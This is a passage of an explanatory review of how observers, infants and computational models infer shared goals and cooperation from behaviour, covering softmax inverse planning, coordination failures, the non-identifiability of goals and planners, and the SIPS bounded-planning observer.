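| The pair's combined path (16 infants) | 6.8 seconds | 9.9 seconds | .006 | 0.79 |

Infants would have reason to find the second kind of inefficiency surprising only if they considered how the choice of gap affected both paths, rather than judging each shape separately. Mascaro and Csibra think infants probably treat the two shapes' actions as parts of one complex action, and may not imagine the partners thinking about each other.

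The effect size for the combined path, measured in standard deviations, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.35, so its larger estimate doesn't show that infants are more sensitive to a pair's inefficiency than to an individual's. Tests of younger infants were inconclusive.

### Testing a guess about collaboration

Moving together is a poor sign of collaboration because competitors can do it too, like the agents that pulled on the same object. Even when it comes from collaboration, it doesn't reveal the shared goal. Mascaro and Csibra propose that observers can use collective efficiency to test a guess about that goal. For example, someone watching firefighters pass buckets along a line might guess that they are trying to put out a fire together. The observer can work out how a team would do this with little effort, then check whether the firefighters are acting that way.

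In terms of Bayes' rule, the expectation of efficiency supplies the likelihood of the actions under each hypothesis, but not the hypotheses themselves. An observer who never considers that the firefighters might share a goal can't confirm it by measuring their efficiency. The experiment doesn't explain how infants first come up with the idea of collaboration, because the six opening films had already shown them the two shapes working together.

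So it is unclear whether infants would expect collective efficiency without such an introduction. *Better Together* (Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues, 2024) omitted the introduction and showed 14-month-olds two agents who had to clear a path to some food. One agent chose between two routes and the other followed. A different group of 24 infants saw each pair of routes.

| Cheaper route | Costlier route | Infants looked longer when the agents took |
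|---|---|---|
| Separate small blocks, one push each | Separate large blocks, three pushes each | The costlier route |
| Separate small blocks, one push each | One shared block, three pushes each | The cheaper route |
| One shared block, two pushes each | A larger shared block, three pushes each | Neither (no significant difference) |

The infants seem to have expected agents to save effort when they worked separately, but to work together when they could, even when that took more effort. The study found no evidence that they expected the agents to choose the easier of two shared tasks. Infants may need to see a collaboration before they judge its efficiency, or the difference between two pushes and three may have been too small for them to notice. Vizmathy and colleagues also point out that the films differed in the number and size of the blocks, which could have affected how long infants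 looked.

Infants may also tolerate some inefficiency between partners because it can be useful. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* notes that adults often slow down or exaggerate a movement to make it easier for a partner to predict. This takes more time or effort, but it may prevent a mistake that would waste even more.

Mascaro and Csibra also leave open whether infants stop expecting collective efficiency when two agents are rivals. If infants still expect it, they should be surprised when one rival blocks the other's path, even though blocking may be the rival's most sensible action.

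## Why poor coordination looks like indifference or rivalry

Two friends who agree to meet at a station may wait at different entrances. Both want to meet and both have picked a sensible place, but anyone watching the cameras would take them for strangers standing alone. An observer who expects partners to be collectively efficient is especially likely to misjudge them, because efficient partners would rarely wait in different places.

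### How a mistake counts against a team

Suppose an observer wants to know whether two agents are together, meaning that they are planning jointly for a shared goal, or apart, meaning that each is pursuing a goal of its own. The calculation is easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "together" divided by the probability of "apart". Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

new log odds = old log odds + log P(action | together) − log P(action | apart)

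An action is evidence of cooperation if partners would be more likely to take it than independent agents would. Under the softmax rule, how likely partners are to make a mistake depends on what it costs the team:

log P(mistake | together) = log P(best action | together) − β × cost of the mistake

A mistake counts against cooperation roughly in proportion to β times the difference in value between the best action and the one taken.

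The proportion is only rough because the observer also has to consider how likely an independent agent would be to do the same thing. Walking into a lamp post is about as surprising for a person on their own as for a person with a partner, so the observer learns nothing about the relationship from it. The mistakes that most weaken the impression of cooperation are those that are costly for a team but sensible for someone acting alone.

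In an invented example, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which is worth 2 more to the team. If β is 1, a partner takes the better action 88% of the time. An independent agent doesn't care which it takes, so it takes the better one 50% of the time.

| Observed actions | Belief that the agents are together |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One good action | 64% |
| One mistake | 19% |
| Two mistakes | 5% |
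| Three mistakes | 1% |

It takes two to three good actions to make up for one mistake, and more as the stakes rise. Independent agents take the good action half the time, so seeing it can at most double the odds of cooperation, but there is no limit to how far a costly mistake can lower them.

### Meeting on the left or the right

Partners can also produce a bad outcome without either of them making a mistake. Suppose A and B want to meet, but they can't communicate and each can go left or right. Meeting on either side is worth 4 to the team, missing each other is worth 0, and β is 1. A goes left and B goes right.

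An observer could treat the pair as a single planner choosing among four combinations, two worth 4 and two worth 0. The probability of this particular split is then

1 ÷ (2e⁴ + 2) ≈ 0.009

But no single planner controls both partners, so each can carry out only their own share of the plan. Since left and right are equally good, each partner has a 0.5 chance of choosing the side the plan gives them. Under this assumption, the split has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

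Suppose that if A and B were strangers, A would go left and B would go right 80% of the time, each for their own reasons. If an observer who starts with even odds sees this split, their belief that A and B are cooperating falls to about 1% when they score the joint plan and about 24% when they score the separate shares. The partners reasoned well but had no way to choose between two equally good plans.

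Of the two figures, only the 1% is an error. If half of all pairs were partners of this kind and half were strangers, 24% of the pairs that split this way would be partners. An observer who guessed "strangers" would be wrong about A and B but making the best use of the evidence. Better modelling can correct the overconfidence without removing the ambiguity.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues score each player's own share of the group plan, and Shum and colleagues also judge hunters one at a time, so neither model makes the more extreme error in a case like this. But scoring players separately is not always better. Suppose the pair meets ten times in a row, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and an observer is judging whether they are partners or strangers who each choose a side at random. Scoring them separately gives partners and strangers the same probability of meeting, so the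 observer learns nothing from the ten meetings. Scoring the joint plan makes a team about 850 times more likely than before. That conclusion is right if the two could have agreed on a side beforehand, so the observer needs to know whether they could.

### Why partners with a shared goal fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures partly by whether the agents' objectives are the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed, and it treats failures caused by incompetence separately. Sorting failures this way requires already knowing what the agents want. An observer trying to infer their goals has to work back from the failure to the objectives, and agents that share a goal can still fail in several ways.

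| Cause | What happens | A clue that this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Equal plans | Two plans are equally good and the partners pick different ones | They succeed as soon as one option stands out |
| Different beliefs | Each is wrong about what the other wants or knows | They recover once one of them finds out |
| Different views of who should give way | Both wait, or both push ahead | They do well when nobody has to give way |
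| Poor skill | One partner knows the plan but can't carry it out | That partner makes the same errors alone |
| Poor timing | Both carry out the right plan, but not at the same moment | They reach the right places at different times |

These causes need different corrections. Practice would help an unskilled partner but wouldn't help A and B choose a side. A stand-off over who should give way arises when the two players' group agents use different values of *w*.

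Several causes can also produce the same visible failure. *CooperBench* (2026) examined AI coding agents that were supposed to work together, and separated the symptoms of their failures from the causes. It traced the failures to agents that didn't pass on key information, didn't keep their commitments, or didn't anticipate what their partners were doing. Even agents that told each other their plans had trouble following through. To an observer, an agent that has lost track of a promise may look the same as one that never meant to keep it.

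The problem also arises when agents coordinate successfully. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that similar cooperative behaviour can often come from many different mechanisms, including concern for others and self-interest. They propose experiments to tell these explanations apart, which suggests that an observer may not be able to settle much by watching alone.

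### Partners mistaken for strangers or rivals

In the left-or-right example, the observer mistook partners for strangers because that was the only alternative it considered. An observer who also considered rivalry could conclude from the same events that the partners were rivals.

Suppose that A might be looking for B while B is trying to hide. Each has to guess what the other will do, so each goes left or right with equal probability, and the chance that A goes left and B goes right is 0.25. The chance is the same for partners who have no way to agree on a side. An observer who compares the two explanations by separate shares therefore has no reason to change their belief after seeing the split. If they score the joint plan instead, their belief in partnership falls from 50% to about 3%, and they become confident of a rivalry that the evidence doesn't support.

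Two of Kleiman-Weiner's measures can help an observer judge whether a failure to cooperate was competition or bad luck. The cost of autonomy, described earlier, is what players lose because no single planner controls them. *Temptation* is how much a player could gain by choosing a best response to a cooperative partner instead of cooperating. In the left-or-right game, the cost of autonomy is about half of the team's 4 points, and temptation is zero because neither player can gain by failing to cooperate. In the earlier payoff table, where betraying a cooperator raised a player's score from 7 to 8, temptation is 1 and there is only one best plan. An observer therefore has more reason to suspect competition when players fail in that game than in the left-or-right game, where failure is more likely to be bad luck.

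### A shared goal that looks unwanted

An observer may also decide that nobody wanted the outcome the agents failed to reach. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give an example with two cars on a two-lane road. The driver of the blue car wants to move into the red car's lane. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for, so both drive too cautiously and get stuck. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals might conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

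Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations with different degrees of misunderstanding. Drivers whose beliefs were moderately wrong could still change lanes, though sometimes aggressively. Larger errors often led to deadlock. So the same kind of misunderstanding can look like hostility or indifference.

The researchers built an observer that infers which lane each driver wants and which lane each driver thinks the other wants. It assumes that each driver works out an equilibrium for the situation as they understand it, then carries out their own part. The two equilibria may not match, so two sensible drivers can end up stuck. For a simpler class of games, Khan and colleagues proved that an observer that ignores such mismatches cannot reduce its prediction error below a minimum, which depends on how much the agents' beliefs differ.

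During the deadlock, even the more detailed observer wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the centre of the road, which would have explained the standstill. When one car began to change lanes, the observer quickly worked out what that driver believed about the other. It never fully identified the other driver's belief, because once the cars had separated, that belief made little difference to how they moved. Modelling beliefs therefore gives the observer more possible explanations for a failure, including wrong ones.

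By the end of the simulation, the simple observer had also identified the lanes both drivers wanted, although it couldn't explain why they had got stuck. It would have done the most harm if it had stopped watching during the deadlock and reported that neither driver wanted to move.

### Luck that looks like teamwork

Observers can also mistake strangers for partners when the strangers happen to do what partners would have done. In the left-or-right example, suppose that each stranger goes their preferred way about 89% of the time, which makes the usual split 80% likely. They then meet on the left by accident about 9% of the time. An observer who started with even odds and saw them meet there would become 84% sure that they were partners if the observer scored the joint plan, or 73% sure if the observer scored each person's share separately.

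This matters when choosing a correction, because anything that makes the observer more forgiving of partners who fail to coordinate may also make them more likely to mistake accidental help for cooperation.

### How people judge failed coordination

The most direct test of these misreadings would show observers pairs of players who share a goal but fail to reach it, vary the reason for the failure, and ask whether the players are cooperating, acting independently or competing. Psychologists don't appear to have run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from Kleiman-Weiner's grid games. After Blue and Yellow collided, a single wait was enough to make people stop seeing Blue as a competitor, but they continued to see Yellow as uncooperative in the moves that followed.

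Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *Observing joint action*, tested whether loose coordination makes partners seem less committed. They showed 219 people films of a man clearing a pile of sand with help from a passing neighbour. In one film, they formed a chain, one filling a bucket and passing it to the other to empty. In the other, they worked side by side, each with his own bucket. They cleared the same amount of sand in both films.

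People expected the helper to stay for 31.8 minutes in the chain and 29.0 minutes when working side by side. The difference was statistically significant but small (d = 0.175). In a later experiment, the helper's phone rang at the end of the film. The 209 viewers rated him more likely to answer it when he was working side by side (an average of 3.42 out of 4) than in the chain (3.10).

Michael and colleagues suggest that partners in a chain rely on each other's next action, so each feels pressure not to waste the other's effort. Viewers asked to imagine being the helper expected to stay longer when the pair worked as a chain. People therefore seem to infer weaker commitment from looser coordination, even when it works equally well. But neither pair failed, and the viewers already knew that the neighbour had decided to help. The ratings measured only how long viewers expected a partnership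 to last, so they don't show whether viewers would have recognised one that was going badly.

It is also unclear whether people generally lean towards seeing rivalry. In *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network Linking Real-Time Social Coordination*, people tried to coordinate rhythmic movements with a virtual partner, then judged whether it had been cooperative or competitive. They were right in 80.3% of trials, mistook competition for cooperation in 10.6%, and mistook cooperation for competition in 9.1%, so their errors were fairly balanced. However, the virtual partner strongly influenced the shared rhythm, which usually ended up matching its intention, so it was easier to judge than a willing but clumsy partner would have been.

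Some people tend to see hostile intent in ambiguous provocations, which psychologists call *hostile attribution bias*. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis of 219 effect sizes that found a small-to-moderate link between this bias and aggression in children (d = 0.33). It also cites a diary study in which aggressive behaviour increased in weeks when the bias did.

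In the calculation, such a person may start with a higher prior on hostility. This would matter most when the evidence is balanced, as when A and B could equally well be partners or a seeker and a hider. Someone who began at 70% for rivalry would still be at 70% after the split, and could feel that nothing had proved them wrong. But these studies are about provocations, such as an apparent slight, so they don't establish that the same people misjudge clumsy teamwork.

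### Making allowances for errors

People don't treat every failure as a sign of bad intentions. *Causal Attribution of Choice Behavior* (1990) found that people explained choices in social dilemmas by ignorance, concern for others, fear and greed. Fear and greed can both lead a player to compete, but a fearful player may want both players to cooperate and doubt that the other will. A model with only a cooperative mode and a competitive mode has trouble representing this player.

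People also consider whether an error has an innocent explanation. In an experiment from *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, participants judged someone who had turned a doorknob the wrong way. Blame ratings averaged 39 when the error fitted the person's habits and 49 when it didn't. They also averaged 39 when the person was under heavy mental load and 49 when the load was light. An observer who doesn't know about a partner's habits or mental load can't make these allowances.

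Blame within a team also depends on the structure of the task. In *Finding fault*, a team succeeded only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. People blamed A to different degrees even when A performed equally badly. A's average blame rating was 5.75 when all four failed. It fell to 3.69 if B succeeded, since the team then didn't need A to succeed. It rose to 6.95 if C and D succeeded and B didn't, because the team would then have succeeded if A had.

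These experiments measure blame, not judgments about goals. Someone can blame a teammate for losing a match without doubting whose side the teammate was on. The inverse planning models described so far don't represent fault separately, so they can treat a teammate's error only as noise or as evidence about the teammate's goal.

### Expecting more errors, or more goodwill

The simplest way to make an observer more forgiving is to lower β, so that mistakes are less surprising. The table applies this to the left-or-right example, assuming that the observer lowers β for partners and strangers alike.

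| How the observer scores the pair | Belief in partnership after the split | Belief after a meeting on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan, β = 1 | 1% | 84% |
| Joint plan, β = 0.5 | 10% | 70% |
| Joint plan, β = 0.25 | 25% | 61% |
| Separate shares, β = 1 | 24% | 73% |

Lowering β to 0.25 gives nearly the same answer after the split as scoring separate shares. But it also makes a successful meeting less informative, because a lower β weakens good evidence along with bad. A low β implies that the partners were careless, when they actually couldn't agree on a side. That implication would be equally wrong for a driver who was mistaken about the other car.

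There may also be no natural value of β. Shum and colleagues used β = 1 to model people's team ratings and β = 5 to model their predictions of the next move, for the same hunters in the same scenes. They chose the values to suit the form of the answers, since people gave ratings on a slider but had to pick a single move. An action worth 2 points less than the best one is about 7 times less probable than the best one at β = 1, and about 22,000 times less probable at β = 5. A value that suits one kind of answer could therefore make a small mistake look like near-proof of disloyalty when used for another. Models of imperfect planning try to be more specific about which errors agents make.

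The observer could instead start with more confidence in cooperation, as people may have done in one of the stag hunt scenes. In log odds, a higher prior adds a fixed amount at the start, while each further mistake subtracts more. An observer who scores the joint plan would have to start at almost 99% to be left at 50% after one split. After seeing two strangers meet by accident once, the same observer would be more than 99% sure they were partners. An observer who scores separate shares would need to start at only 76%, which might be reasonable for colleagues but not for people passing in the street.

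### Watching for repair

Continuing to watch, when possible, is a better way to avoid misreading poor coordination. Unlike strangers, partners who have missed each other still want to meet. A joint plan covers what to do after a failed attempt, so the observer can check whether the agents' next actions fit such a plan.

Suppose A is now on the left and B on the right, and each can stay or cross to the other side. If they are partners, they have the same problem as before, and each is equally likely to cross or stay. If they are strangers, each is already where they want to be and has only a 2% chance of crossing. The table shows the observer's belief after the second move, starting from 50% before the first.

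| Second move | Belief in partnership, separate shares | Belief in partnership, joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses and B stays | 80% | 22% |
| Both cross and miss each other again | over 99% | 20% |
| Both stay | 8% | 0.01% |

The second row is a failure, but it is the strongest evidence of a shared goal for an observer who scores each agent's share separately, because two strangers would almost never both give up the place they wanted and swap sides. The evidence lies in whether the agents are trying to correct the problem, and a failed correction can show this even better than a successful one. An observer who scores the joint plan misses this, because two consecutive failures are very unlikely for partners under that method.

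As the last row shows, if A and B each wait for the other to arrive, they look just like strangers who are happy where they are.

Other research links repair to cooperation. In an experiment from *Mechanisms for mutual support in motor interactions*, people completed a sequence of button presses with a partner who sometimes made errors. They performed better when their own next press matched the one that would have corrected the partner's error. The researchers interpret this as a sign of an implicit tendency to correct a partner's mistakes. *Turning on the we-mode*, a review of research on joint action, cites two studies in which people felt more committed to partners who adjusted their behaviour to keep the interaction running smoothly than to partners who didn't. The people in these studies were interacting with the partner themselves, so outside observers might respond differently.

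Repairing a coordination failure is better evidence of a shared goal than of concern for the other person. In the left-or-right game, a selfish player who benefits from meeting would also cross over to look for the other player. Likewise, a competitor may wait after a collision only to avoid losing points in another. To infer more than a shared interest in the outcome, the observer would need to see a repair in which the agent lost more than it gained.

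The agents also need a chance to try again after a failure. In the stag hunt, a hunter who took a hare after misjudging a partner's plans could not make up for the mistake, because the catch ended the game. If the partners mistake a failure for hostility, one may retaliate instead of trying again. An observer who arrives at that point will see a real conflict between two people who began with the same goal.

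## How much error the assumption tolerates, and models that plan imperfectly

Lowering β lets an observer expect more mistakes, but only random ones, and many mistakes follow a pattern. An observer who knew that someone regularly leaves home without their keys could still work out where that person meant to go. But an observer usually has to learn an agent's goals and habits from the same behaviour, and behaviour alone can't separate the two.

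### Why watching can't separate goals from skill

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the agent follows.

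Many pairs are compatible with the same behaviour. For any planner p, there is a perverse planner, −p, that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If the perverse planner also has the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A planner that always picks the best action for reward R acts exactly like one that always picks the worst action for reward −R. For example, a chess player who keeps winning may want to win and play very well, or may want to lose but mistakenly choose the move most likely to win every time.

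In the softmax rule, a perverse planner has a negative β. For a single choice, exp(β × Q) stays the same if β and Q both change sign. In the earlier example with two doors, an agent that wants door A and has a β of 2 steps towards door A 88% of the time, and so does an agent that wants door B and has a β of −2.

Other compatible pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour, so the observer learns nothing from them. The agent might want nothing and have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Or it might get a reward of 1 for each action it takes and have a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.

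Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. This could be serious for an assistant that acts on what it infers. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward compatible with the agent's behavior under which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

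### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a pair's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to reject the perverse planner.

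The uninformative pairs may be simpler than the true one. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the agent's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than that policy. The uninformative pairs add almost nothing to the policy, but the true pair also has to specify the agent's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to explain how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

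The claim about minus signs is a theorem, but it assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program. The claim that the true pair is complicated is only a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples.

A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares pairs that predict the same behaviour to two scientific theories that will always make the same predictions, so that people could use either. Either pair is enough for someone who only wants to predict the agent, but someone who wants to help the agent has to choose between R and −R, and the wrong choice would give it the opposite of what it wants.

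### A bad partner or a good rival

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single agent. With two agents, reversing the signs for only one changes that agent's goal and the relationship between the two.

Return to A and B, who can each go left or right. Meeting is worth 4, and B expects A to go left 75% of the time. If B wants to meet, going left is worth 3 and going right is worth 1. If B wants to avoid A, these values are −3 and −1. A skilled hider with β = 1 goes left with probability

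exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(−1)) ≈ 12%

If B is a partner who wants to meet but has a β of −1, multiplying 3 and 1 by −1 gives the same 12%. This partner and the rival would act alike whatever they expected A to do. A therefore can't distinguish a partner who reliably spoils a shared aim from a skilled rival by B's moves, and has no reason to respond to them differently.

The same moves have four explanations of this kind:

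| What A wants | How A chooses | What B wants | How B chooses | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To meet | Well | To meet | Perversely | Partners |
| To meet | Well | To avoid A | Well | Seeker and hider |
| To avoid B | Perversely | To meet | Perversely | Hider and seeker |
| To avoid B | Perversely | To avoid A | Well | Both want to stay apart |

Ordinary clumsiness doesn't produce this exact match. The two would meet half the time if B chose at random, but they meet only 31% of the time with the perverse B. The observer therefore faces the full problem only when partners fail more often than they would by chance.

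### What can break the tie

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and Baker and colleagues' model already includes it.

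The theorem matters more in ordinary cases than for a negative β, which hardly anyone would consider. Someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. Neither explanation requires a perverse planner, and an observer who only counts cigarettes can't tell which is correct.

An observer could also study the agent on a task where its goal is known. If B has been promised a prize for meeting A and still keeps missing A, the observer learns something about how B plans and can use it on tasks where B's goal is unknown. This assumes that B makes the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks. Learning a planner from data is also difficult in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into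 significant practical problems.

Other evidence can help too. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which a man carrying a stack of books bangs them against the doors of a closed cabinet and makes a puzzled noise. An 18-month-old walks over and opens the doors. The noise suggests that the man wasn't trying to hit the cabinet. But the noise is also behaviour, and a person could sound puzzled when things went well, so the observer still has to assume that people usually sound puzzled when they are. This assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of how people plan.

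### Which errors leave the inferred goal intact

Suppose the observer accepts some model of how agents choose, and the model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the common models tolerate. Their definition has three parts:

- *f* is the observer's model, which gives the policy it expects for each possible reward.
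- *g* is the rule by which the agent really chooses.
- The observer sees the policy that *g* produces from the true reward, and settles on a reward from which *f* would produce the same policy.

The assumed model *f* tolerates the actual model *g* if the reward the observer infers is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stronger standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that *f* gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that *g* never produces a policy that *f* rules out.

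| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates when finding the best policies | Errors it tolerates when ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents always act optimally | None | None |
| Softmax | Any rule that sometimes takes every action and makes the best actions the most likely | Only a wrong β |

The optimality model cannot tolerate error because an observer using it concludes that whatever the agent does is best. That conclusion is right only if the agent acts optimally.

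The bottom right entry comes from a theorem that Skalse and Abate state most carefully in their longer 2024 paper. In words, it is:

*For any β > 0, the softmax model with that β tolerates* g*, by the standard of ranking all policies, if and only if* g *is a different softmax model with the same transition rule and the same discounting of later rewards. The β in* g *must be positive and may depend on the reward.*

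Suppose an agent chooses among three options worth 2, 1 and 0 to it. If its β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers gaps in value twice as large as the true ones but ranks the options correctly. Suppose instead that the agent isn't a softmax chooser and picks the three options 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, respectively. The observer still identifies the best option, because the agent picks it most often, but wrongly concludes that the agent prefers the worst option to the middle one.

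An observer who assumes the wrong β can still rank each person's options correctly, but may make mistakes when adding up rewards across people. Suppose plan X is worth 2 more than plan Y to Ana, and plan Y is worth 3 more than plan X to Ben, so plan Y is better for the pair. An observer who assumes that both have a β of 1 when Ana's is really 2 will think that plan X is worth 4 more to her, and will recommend plan X.

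The theorem also assumes unlimited observations and an observer who can consider any reward. It therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that changing β can reverse a judgment about whether two people are partners, because that observer had seen only a few moves and was choosing between fixed explanations.

### Small errors with large effects

The softmax model is not robust to errors about how the world works or how much the agent discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the worst-case error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount, the error can reach 0.5.

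For example, a reward function might give an agent a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, when it leaves. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 on entry and the two cancel. If the multiplier is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, so every visit has a net value of −10, which could outweigh everything else the agent wants. Because the reward and penalty can be any size, any difference between the two multipliers, however small, could have this effect.

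Skalse and Abate also proved that a small change in the observed policy can correspond to a large change in the inferred reward in any model, such as softmax, where the policy varies continuously with the reward. Observers normally estimate a policy from a limited number of actions, so their estimates usually contain small errors.

These worst cases show that an observer's inference isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but they don't show that most inferences are wrong. Few people have goals like the reward for visiting the room. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the observer doesn't exclude the true reward.

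For an observer of real people, the more serious limit is the condition in the bottom left of the table, that the best actions must be the most likely. A person who doesn't plan far enough ahead can violate it when it matters most. For example, they may be quite likely to use their only key on the wrong door because it is closer.

### Modelling specific mistakes

Researchers have tried to describe such mistakes directly. Skalse and Abate report that Evans and colleagues studied agents whose discounting changes over time, as people's seems to, and that Singh and colleagues studied risk-sensitive agents. Chan and colleagues compared many models of human bias and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

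A common cause of mistakes is that planning itself takes effort. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer around this idea, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. Its model of the agent works as follows:

1. The agent has a goal, and starts to search for a way to reach it.
2. It stops after considering a limited number of states. This budget varies at random from one search to the next. With the settings used in most tests, it averages about 38 states.
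3. During the search, it favours states that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal, but not perfectly. The probability of exploring a state is proportional to exp(−estimated total cost ÷ γ), where a higher γ makes the search more random.
4. It carries out the partial plan it has found.
5. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it searches again from wherever it is.

The formula in step 3 is another softmax rule, but it puts the randomness in the agent's planning instead of its movements. An agent that forms a bad plan may follow it for several steps.

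The observer keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to guesses that predict its movements and less to the rest. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer copies the successful ones and drops the unlikely ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or revise a plan from the point where the plan stopped matching the agent's movements. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end.

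MIT CSAIL gives the example of watching a friend cook. After seeing them make dough, you might guess that they will slice apples or fetch pecans, without working out every recipe they could be following. A standard softmax observer has to solve the whole planning problem for every goal in advance, which quickly becomes impractical.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to SIPS. To choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, SIPS assumes that agents search towards their goals and fail because they stop searching too soon rather than because they are trying to fail.

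### Why a dead end can reveal the goal

Tan and colleagues tested SIPS in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one film, the agent collects a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and unlocks the first of the doors on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the blue gem.

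An observer who expects agents to plan all the way to their goal would take opening the door as evidence against the blue gem being the goal, because an agent that wanted it would hardly ever lock itself out. If the observer instead expects partial plans, the same action is evidence for the blue gem, because it brought the agent closer to that gem and a short search might not have reached the next door.

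Suppose the agent is equally likely to want the blue gem or a yellow one that needs no key. Suppose also that an agent that wants yellow opens the blue gem's first door 10% of the time, while one that wants blue opens it 2% of the time if it sees the problem and 90% of the time if it doesn't.

| What the observer assumes about an agent that wants blue | Probability that it opens the door | Belief in blue afterwards |
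|---|---|---|
| It always sees the problem | 2% | 17% |
| It misses the problem 40% of the time | 37% | 79% |

Lowering β would only move the belief back towards 50%. The second observer goes above 50% because it expects this particular mistake from an agent that wants this gem.

### How well SIPS works

In a pilot study, Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten films, six of which included a detour or a failure. The participants' judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's estimates and at 0.51 with those of a softmax observer. In one film, the agent turned back to fetch a second key it needed for the blue gem. The participants' judgments and SIPS's estimates then shifted to the blue gem, but the softmax observer's estimates still favoured the yellow one. The reversal was fairly likely under the softmax model, because random movements often undo earlier ones.

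The researchers also tested accuracy on four kinds of task, using both efficient and inefficient agents. The table shows how often each observer's top choice was correct after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's actions. The last column is for a softmax observer that was given the agents' paths in advance so that it could focus its calculations on the relevant states.

| Task | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax with advance access |
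|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3 goals) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacking servers (20 goals) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The middle column makes softmax look worse than it is. In the gem and server tasks, that observer did no better than guessing because it ran out of time before working out the values of the actions. The observer with advance access is a fairer test of the softmax rule, and by the end it was more accurate than SIPS on every task. But SIPS often recognises a goal earlier and needs far less computation. On the gem task it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the ordinary softmax observer.

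SIPS assumes a particular way of planning, so Tan and colleagues also tested it on agents that planned differently. On the gem task, after three quarters of the actions, it was right 73% of the time when its assumptions were correct, 79% for five human players and 58% for softmax agents. On the spelling task, it was right 87% of the time when its assumptions were correct, 73% for human players and 82% for softmax agents. Its worst result was 43%, for spelling agents that used a cruder estimate of how close they were to finishing.

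These results are encouraging, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee Skalse and Abate looked for. SIPS also inferred goals from a short list that always included the right one.

### How people judge mistaken agents

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to the SIPS model, besides planning too little. An agent can make an *action mistake*, such as dropping a block by accident. It can also make a *goal mistake*, in which it temporarily pursues something similar to what it wants, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear".

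The researchers tested the model in two experiments, each with 16 films. In the first, 18 people guessed which gem an agent wanted. In the second, 27 people guessed which of five words an agent was trying to spell. The full model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. The correlations were lower for a softmax model and for versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake.

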